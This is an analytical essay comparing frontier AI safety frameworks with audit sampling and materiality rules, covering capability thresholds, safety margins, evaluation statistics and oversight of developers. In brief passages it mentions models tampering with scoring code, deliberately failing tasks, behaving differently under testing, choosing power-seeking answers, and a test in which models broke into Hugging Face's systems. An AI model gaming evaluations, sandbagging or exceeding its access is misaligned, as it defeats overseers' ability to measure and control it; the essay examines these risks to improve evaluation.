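Anthropic once had a numerical margin. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below a dangerous level, measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic also planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next test.

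Anthropic did not know how test scores rise with compute, which it needed to know to turn the buffer into a cut-off. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic dropped the figure that month because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise buffer.

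Anthropic's 2024 policy instead required it to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, and the current version calls for strong arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic said it made the change because a test chosen in advance can miss a new danger or stop a harmless model. But "sufficiently far" gives outsiders much less to check than a claim about a factor of six.

The type of release affects the safeguards. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for the stronger protections it applies to models that may reach its CB-1 threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Under the 2024 rules, Anthropic had to have testers intensively attack the safeguards on any generally available ASL-3 system. For internal use and trusted customers, access controls and monitoring were enough, although the capability threshold was the same.

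### Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's levels

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each one, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before Google next assesses it. Google doesn't publish the distance between the two thresholds. It may test more often or move the alert threshold if models are improving so fast that this distance is too small.

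The margin formula in the previous section covers a single model tested once, so it leaves out this growth. A developer could subtract a further amount for it. In the hacking example, the cut-off is 49.9%. If the model gains one percentage point a month and the next assessment is six months away, the developer should start preparing at 43.9%. This allowance arguably should be larger for downloadable weights, which users can keep improving for years, but Google's framework doesn't make that adjustment.

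Google can also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy. But a company could also do it to avoid acting on an inconvenient result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Its reviewers must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the critical level. This logic is sound, because the developer assumes the worst about the model and relies entirely on the safeguards. It is also demanding, because with the 1% tolerated risk from the earlier example, the safeguards could fail no more than 1% of the time.

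One passage in Google's framework comes close to the idea that the elicitation gap depends on the user. Google accepts that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability, which calls for more conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for dangerous abilities in AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does. For these abilities, it may also judge a model by how much the model has sped up Google's own work.

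OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability can amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability can open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a level, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the document gives no details of the evaluations. An outsider therefore can't work out the margin.

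OpenAI's adversarial training of gpt-oss before it published the weights is the clearest case of a developer testing more strictly because of the type of release. OpenAI changed the test to match what attackers could do but kept its High threshold the same.

### The EU's safety margin

Only the EU Code, of the four documents, requires a margin by name. According to the European Commission, independent experts prepared it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

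A company that follows the Code defines measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. It must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or people get around the safeguards.

The first of these is the growth that Google's alert thresholds allow for, and the second is the elicitation gap. The third can overlap with the acceptable chance of a miss. A developer may already have lowered that chance to allow for weak safeguards, and widening the margin as well would count the same weakness twice.

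The Code requires only a margin "appropriate" to the risk and gives no figure or formula, although the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the duty as one to quantify the margin. The Code lists the way a company releases a model among the sources of risk, so a developer could justify a wider margin for downloadable weights. Another developer could use the same margin for every release and still argue that it was appropriate.

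Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended building margins into thresholds a few months before the Code appeared. The Code contains much the same advice, which lets a regulator ask about it. But the company still chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, just as audit firms choose their own percentages for performance materiality.

### Acting without a clear result

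Developers have applied stronger safeguards when they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections even though it had not concluded that the model needed them.

One test behind the decision had a cut-off and a visible margin. Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the model's system card, an improvement of about 2.5 times. Anthropic estimated from its risk models that an improvement of five times or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

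Opus 4's result was therefore below the lower figure, but Anthropic applied the protections anyway because the result was too close to it. If the internet-only group had averaged 22%, the improvement would have been almost 2.9 times. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time, improved scores by 1.7 times and got only the standard protections.

A false alarm would have done fairly little harm in this case, because the new filters targeted a narrow set of weapons-related requests and most customers could use the model as before. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Both companies controlled access to their models. They might have wanted stronger evidence if the precaution had been to keep the weights private.

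Anthropic met the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That commitment works like a much lower cut-off for one precaution. A report is a small burden compared with delaying a release, so Anthropic could tolerate many false alarms.

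### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold for AI research is unusual because one way of meeting it involves a number. Anthropic will treat it as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

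Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training that normally becomes nine times more effective in a year would instead become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two.

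Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A margin of only 5% would have put the cut-off at 1.9, below the July estimate. Anthropic would still have had to consider the other conditions. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took the opposite view after reading METR's later assessment and Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

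In early November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it filed a further amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

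Here, a forecast serves as the margin. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits to observe a doubling will act late. With a forecast it can act earlier, as it could with an alert threshold. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

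The decision wasn't a response to a riskier release either, because the danger comes mainly from what happens inside the company. Anthropic's planned precautions therefore include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

### When a model passes the hardest test

OpenAI also said at first that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). It later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

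The UK's AI Security Institute supported that rating in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Both Astra models also did original security research during the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

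The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on a company with an alert security team, but it strongly suggests that the test can no longer measure how capable these models are.

If OpenAI had set the cut-off on this network at success in half of all runs, both Astra models would have been above it and GPT-5.6 Sol below it. Lowering the cut-off to one run in ten, or to any other level above zero, would not have changed these results, so a margin on this test could not have warned OpenAI before Astra arrived. An earlier warning would have had to come from an easier network or from a measure of partial progress, such as the number of steps a model completes.

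A stricter cut-off changes nothing for models that already succeed every time, because they have triggered every precaution attached to the test. OpenAI's remaining decisions concern safeguards and access, though harder tests could still help. The EU Code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, which pushes companies to keep defining something harder to test for.

### Changing the model or the release

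The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights, the riskiest kind of release, in November. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

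Moonshot changed the model without changing any cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, both versions of the new model would have counted as dangerous and the previous model as safe. Removing the material would change the decision only if the cut-off lay between 81% and 90.5%.

Removing knowledge from a model has an advantage over teaching it to refuse, because a user can't recover the knowledge just by undoing the refusals. But someone with the weights can train the model on attack material from elsewhere. The 81% may then understate what a modified version could do, and the elicitation gap would be larger than before the removal. Moonshot could estimate that gap by doing the training itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

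AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was instead withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a trusted-access programme among the model's safety measures. Google counts limited access as a safeguard in its framework because a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one.

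### How outsiders rate the company policies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

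Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. Without one, a developer can't do the calculation in the previous section. It could still decide that open weights need a stricter cut-off, but it couldn't say how much stricter. The companies also generally didn't say what level of capability would make them pause development.

The scores measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice. They also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 and Google's April update. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's update, welcomes a new, lower set of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, but finds that Google relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

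### Who should set the thresholds

An AI developer decides what counts as dangerous and loses revenue if it finds its own model dangerous. Auditors who had far less at stake still tended to choose the loosest threshold their firms allowed.

The companies have also kept the right to change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argued that steady progress isn't a sign of the runaway acceleration it worries about. It published the change with its reasons, and four months later it declared the revised threshold met. Still, Anthropic had narrowed the conditions for meeting the threshold when it was close to doing so, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement.

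Google's framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. This reasoning holds for each release taken alone, but it lets the least careful developer loosen the standard for the others.

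Outside reviewers provide some check. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the reviewer. These rules resemble those on auditors' independence. But the reviewer comments on a risk report after Anthropic has chosen the thresholds, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

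Anthropic has also had control over what reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto or redact their work for METR, though it did neither. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

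Anthropic's judgement about the AI research threshold affects when a full outside review is compulsory. The policy requires one if a risk report covers a model that crosses that threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic has declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, but says its newest released model doesn't meet it. It is therefore unclear whether a heavily redacted report on its current models would require this review if the Trust didn't ask for one.

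Developers have a serious argument against binding themselves to strict thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose influence. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

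This is an argument against one company adopting a strict threshold alone. If every developer had to meet the same threshold, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Anthropic accepts this, and says in its policy that third-party oversight of all the leading developers is probably the best way to apply its recommendations.

A regulator would know less about the models than their developers do, and fixed tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found with its buffer. The regulator could avoid part of that problem by setting only the risk it will tolerate for each kind of release and leaving developers to choose the tests. A developer would then have to state its cut-off and explain the margin, including its assumptions about elicitation and progress after release. Under the EU Code, developers are already expected to give this explanation, but they decide for themselves how much risk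 to tolerate.

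## Why severe AI harms offer no population to sample

A regulator that limits the risk of each kind of release needs a way to check that developers stay within the limit. Auditors can check a balance of £10 million by testing about a hundred invoices, because a random sample supports a conclusion about all the invoices it came from. Nobody can draw a comparable sample of the severe harms a model might cause. Developers can sample test tasks and sometimes users' requests to learn what a model can do and how often it misbehaves, but they learn much less about how much harm will follow.

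### What an audit sample depends on

An auditor can reason from a sample to the whole population, or "entire set of data" in the words of IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), because accounts have five convenient features. (IAASA is the Irish audit regulator.)

Auditors draw a sample from a list, such as the company's ledger for unpaid invoices. If the list is incomplete, a larger sample doesn't help. PCAOB's *AS 2315* points out that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, they can instead sample shipping documents, which should include goods that left the warehouse without appearing in the accounts.

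An auditor can select any item on the list for the sample. If the company refused to show the auditor any invoices from one branch, the auditor could conclude nothing about that branch from the other branches' invoices.

The size of an error usually has a limit. An invoice for £20,000 that should not exist overstates the accounts by £20,000 and no more. Monetary-unit sampling, which treats each recorded pound as an item, relies on this limit, according to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, an American report. The limit also shows the auditor where the largest overstatements could be. The PCAOB suggests examining every item that could be wrong by more than the tolerable amount, and sampling only the others. (Understatements have no such limit. A debt of £20,000 recorded as £2,000 is wrong by nine times its recorded amount, so auditors look for those in other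 ways.)

The set is fixed at the year end, so a customer who orders more goods in March can't change what the company was owed in December.

Finally, auditors can measure errors in one unit, money, so they can add the error projected from a sample to errors from the rest of the accounts and compare the total with what readers can tolerate.

Auditors also have some idea of how many errors to expect. The National Academies cite a study in which the median error rate was 2.4% of items across 55 sets of customer balances and 15.4% across 26 sets of stock records. The researchers chose data with many errors, so ordinary accounts are probably more accurate.

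### How severe AI harms differ

To build a list like the ledger, a developer would have to think of every way its model could cause severe harm, through misuse or malfunction. Barnett and Thiergart identify this as an assumption behind any claim that a model is safe because it did badly in evaluations. They give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that human experts have missed and so could not have listed. A list of what customers might do with OpenAI's models would also have missed the malfunction in which they broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it happened during an internal test. An auditor who distrusts the ledger can check the shipping documents, but the developer has no second source that it knows to include the missing harms.

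Testers can't sample some harms even when they know about them. They can't release a virus to see how many people it kills, or shut down a working hospital's network. They use laboratory problems and simulated networks instead, and their results apply directly only to those. For example, the Astra models' success on an undefended simulated network doesn't show how often they would succeed against a hospital with alert staff.

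The harm also has no recorded amount to limit it. Two people might ask a model the same question about growing a virus, and one might be a student who does nothing with the answer while the other goes on to start an epidemic. A developer can give extra attention to dangerous topics, much as an auditor checks the largest invoices, but can't tell from the question how many deaths could follow from the answer.

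The possible uses also keep changing after the test. A scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking without changing the model, so any conclusion an evaluator had drawn from sampling its earlier attempts would no longer have held.

Adding up the harm is difficult too. An attack on a hospital's computers might delay operations, expose patients' records and cost the hospital money. Economists can price each of these, but the total depends heavily on the prices they choose. The harms may also interact. If attackers disable two neighbouring hospitals at once, neither can take the other's patients, so the damage may be more than twice that of a single attack. An auditor's method of multiplying up from a sample would then underestimate the total harm.

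Even if a complete list existed, attackers would not choose from it at random. Auditors also face dishonest people, but a manager who invents invoices has to enter them in the ledger before the auditor draws the sample, without knowing which ones the auditor will pick. An attacker can act after the developer has finished testing, try many approaches and keep whichever works. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A developer who tries 3,000 prompts at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who finds one may be able to reuse it and share it. A model may also perform differently during testing, so even a well-chosen test can misrepresent how it will behave in use.

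A developer that runs a model on its own servers does have one list an auditor would recognise, the log of past requests. It could draw 1,000 requests at random from last month's log and estimate how often its safeguards let through something they should have blocked. This is a good way to measure common failures, but the log doesn't record what users did with the model's answers. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer has no such log.

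### What a developer can conclude from a clean test

A developer might run thousands of random trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Auditors use the same calculation when a sample contains no errors. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) explains that a widely used method then multiplies this bound by the recorded total. If an auditor checks 100 items from a £10 million balance and finds no errors, the bound is 2.95%, or £295,000. This is just under the tolerable amount of £300,000 in the earlier example, because the calculation is the sample-size formula in reverse.

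If an AI model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out one failure in every 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. The bound applies only to the kind of use the developer sampled. If all 3,000 trials used ordinary customers' questions, the developer would know almost nothing about what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

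The auditor can turn a percentage into an amount of money because a false pound overstates the balance by at most one pound. A developer that has limited the failure rate to 0.1% still can't calculate a limit on the harm without knowing how bad a single failure could be.

### When a few events cause most of the harm

If most failures do a similar amount of damage, a developer can learn a lot from the average of past ones. If a few do far more damage than all the others, the average of past failures can be badly misleading. The Pareto distribution is a common way to describe losses of this kind:

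P(loss greater than x) = (m/x)^a

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail exponent. The lower the exponent, the more likely very large losses are. If *a* is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

For higher exponents, events larger than *x* account for a share (*m*/*x*)^(*a* − 1) of the expected loss. If *x* is the size that one event in 1,000 exceeds, which is roughly the largest loss to expect in a record of 1,000 events, then the share that such a record could leave out is (1/1,000)^((*a* − 1)/*a*).

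| Tail exponent | Typical largest of 1,000 losses, if the smallest is 1 | Share of expected loss from still larger events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 32 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 534 | 53% |

If the exponent is 3, losses above the typical largest loss in a record of 1,000 events contribute very little to the expected loss, but if it is 1.1, they contribute more than half. About 37% of 1,000-event records would contain no losses that large, and with an exponent of 1.1, averaging the losses in one of those records would greatly underestimate the danger.

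Invoices can also vary enormously in size, but the auditor sees every recorded amount before drawing the sample and can check all the large ones. A developer cannot see the sizes of harms beforehand. The exponent for AI harms is unknown, and they may not follow a Pareto distribution. Even so, the developer would need some evidence that the tail is thin before using the average of past harms to predict future ones.

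### Testing for extreme reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began to put computers in control of aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be too little evidence for a good estimate.

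Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

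The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if the versions share a weakness, they might fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could then test them for 100 years, probably never see a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was about 1,000 times as reliable as it was. An experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program found far more joint failures than independence would predict. An AI developer takes the same risk if it multiplies the failure rates of a classifier, the model's refusals and account monitoring, since one well-disguised request might get past all three.

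Even a perfect test record is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no other information should conclude from a period without failures. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

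They applied similar reasoning to a developer's track record. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, an AI company that had released ten models without a catastrophe would have a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of causing one with the next. That is probably too gloomy, because few people would start from complete ignorance. But most of the extra confidence would have to come from other reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, because ten safe releases add little. The rule also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and a much more capable model may not.

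Extremely reliable systems are still possible. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year until a large failure in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that a new system will do as well. Engineers can gain some confidence by keeping a design simple or making only small changes to a proven one. These approaches help less with a large AI model, which is far from simple and may differ greatly from its predecessor.

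Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far longer tests because computers have since become much faster. But the more tests engineers run, the more their conclusions depend on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

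AI developers can take advantage of this change because they can run many copies of a model at once. Ten million copies would complete 10 billion hours of testing in about six weeks. But if the grading program failed to recognise an unfamiliar kind of dangerous answer, it would go on missing it however long the test ran. Extra copies also don't help to measure harm in the world, because there is only one world to observe. In the earlier example, a regulator will accept at most a one-in-a-million yearly increase in the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. By the 3/*n* rule, showing by observation alone that the yearly chance was as low as one in a million would take about three million years without an attack.

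### Treating test tasks as a sample

Evaluators can reply that they do have a population to sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating a test's questions as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of similar questions. The earlier cut-off calculations relied on this assumption.

This approach lets evaluators judge how much of a score is luck and how many tasks they need. It can also help them avoid overstating a score's precision when questions are related, as they often are. For example, if a test asks several questions about the same passage, a model that gets one right is likely to get most of the others right. When Miller allowed for this on a reading test called DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

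The effect could be large in tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's biology test asked three questions on each laboratory procedure. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the 156 questions would be only as informative as 52 independent ones. If the 150 hacking tasks in the earlier example came in groups of three that behaved the same way, the standard error would rise from 4 points to 6.9, and the cut-off for a 5% chance of a miss would fall from 48.4% to 43.6%. Having the model answer the same questions again helps only up to a point, because it can't remove the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. In one of Miller's examples, unlimited repetition cuts the standard error by about 42%.

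The weak point is the assumption of random draws. The procedures in OpenAI's test were ones that the scientists it asked happened to have used. Nobody has a list of every procedure that could help someone make a weapon, so evaluators can't check this population for completeness the way an auditor would check a ledger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can predict a model's score on further tasks from the same set, but object that real-world tasks don't come from that set.

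Even a random sample of tasks would not be a sample of harms. If a model solves 60% of laboratory problems, the developer still doesn't know how many people will try to build a weapon with it, whether anyone will stop them or how many people would die. Miller's method therefore helps with one term in the risk equation, the chance that the evaluation misses a dangerous ability. The developer has to estimate the other terms, and the severity of the harm, another way.

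### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test with no failures may contain more information than the 3/*n* rule uses, because the rule counts each trial only as a pass or a failure. A prompt that a model usually refuses may still cause a failure once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each prompt and uses the prompts that came closest to failure to predict failures that have not yet happened.

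The method takes the ten prompts from a small set that have the highest chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, and converts each chance *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts increases, so extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in a million attempts and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. The forecast would be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

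Jones and colleagues tried this with prompts asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. With that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Still, a developer would learn much more from such a forecast than from a test that produced no failures.

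They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-protective answers to multiple-choice questions when given different standing instructions. The average error was about 5 percentage points, but the model might act differently when its responses aren't limited to set options.

They also find that a model can be risky even if no single prompt is likely to produce dangerous output. If each of 500,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, at least one will almost certainly do so.

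The method still requires the developer to say in advance which behaviour to look for, so it can't find a danger nobody has listed. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance that the model would produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is only a rough proxy for whether it would give useful instructions. Their test prompts and simulated deployment came from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't change tactics in response to the model. They suggest developers could build more realistic test sets from past requests or small trials with real users, but recognise that attackers may adapt.

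Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is a million-fold increase. They expect the method to work at such scales because the line on their logarithmic plot has to extend only slightly further. Butler and Finelli's example of joint failures is a reason for caution, since a separate cause of failure could be too rare to affect the test and yet cause most failures at the larger scale. A developer that monitors use of its model could reduce this problem by updating the forecast as real requests arrive, but it couldn't do this for copies running on other people's computers.

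### What incident records add

Growing records of AI incidents come closer to a population of harms, because they include events that hurt someone. Developers can use them to find dangers they had not thought of, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, and to see which safeguards fail in practice. For common harms such as fraud, good records might eventually let them estimate reasonably well how often the harms happen and how much damage they do.

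The PCAOB's warning about omitted items applies to these records too. Victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and companies have reasons not to report their own failures. If recorded incidents double, the cause could be more harm, more use of AI or better reporting. Investigators could look for missing cases in insurance claims or hospital records, much as auditors look for unrecorded sales in shipping documents. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how often people used the models without causing harm.

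Even from a complete record of incidents, investigators would learn little about the worst harms. Suppose they had 1,000 incidents whose losses followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1. They would typically be unable to tell from those incidents whether the exponent was 1.03 or 1.17, so events larger than the typical largest of 1,000 could account for anywhere from about 37% to 81% of expected loss. Even that range holds only if losses larger than any yet recorded follow the same curve as the smaller ones. And if nobody has yet used AI to start an epidemic, the record will contain no such epidemics, whether the chance of one next year is one in a million or one in ten.

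## Rules for strictness that need no population

A developer that can't estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic still has to decide how strict its evaluations should be. Auditors face this problem more often than you would expect from their sampling formulas. They can't learn from a sample whether the finance director is lying or how a lawsuit will end, so auditing standards have other rules for such cases. Toxicologists and safety engineers also have rules for dangers whose frequency they can't measure.

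### Findings that matter at any size

Suppose the auditor of the company with overall materiality of £500,000 discovers that its finance director has charged £4,000 of family holidays to the business. The effect on profit is trivial, but AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* treats a small fraud by senior management as ordinarily material, because it casts doubt on the people who run the company's controls. A motive can also make a small misstatement material, for example if managers overstated profit by £50,000 to stay within the terms of a loan.

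Auditors mostly don't design tests to find errors that could matter only because of their nature. The FRC and the PCAOB both accept that searching for all of them isn't practical. The rule therefore affects how auditors treat the errors they find, but has little effect on how hard they look.

An AI evaluator could similarly decide in advance that some findings count whatever the score. In the hacking example, a model that solves 40 of the 150 tasks is far below the cut-off of 75. But if the records show that it changed the scoring code on one task or deliberately failed another, the evaluator can no longer trust the 40. Auditors who find fraud have to reconsider what management has told them and the evidence they have already gathered, and the evaluator should likewise reconsider the model's other results. Either finding weakens the evidence that the model isn't dangerous at hacking, even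 though it doesn't prove that the model is.

### Fraud and compulsory tests

Fraud is harder to find than error because someone is hiding it. Managers may forge documents, and if several people cooperate, false evidence can look convincing. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, addresses this partly through a rule that leaves auditors no discretion. Because managers can override a company's controls in unpredictable ways, auditors must treat override as a fraud risk at every company, however honest the managers seem. They must test ledger entries, look for bias in the company's estimates and ask whether unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose.

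Some of this work still uses a population, since auditors have to gather evidence that the list of ledger entries is complete. But they don't rely on a random draw. They have to include entries made at the end of the period, for instance, and must make some tests unpredictable so managers can't prepare for them.

Auditors must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. They can rebut the presumption, but IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a summary of the new standard, emphasises that the circumstances for doing so are limited.

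The IAASB's most disputed change was to delete the sentence in the old fraud standard that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them. Accounting firms feared that the deletion would seem to create a new duty to authenticate documents, while audit regulators wanted the IAASB to remove the same idea from its general standard too. Auditors still don't have to design tests to find forgeries, but they must investigate if something suggests one. The board also refused to limit follow-up to suspected frauds large enough to be material, because an auditor can't judge the effect of a fraud before understanding it.

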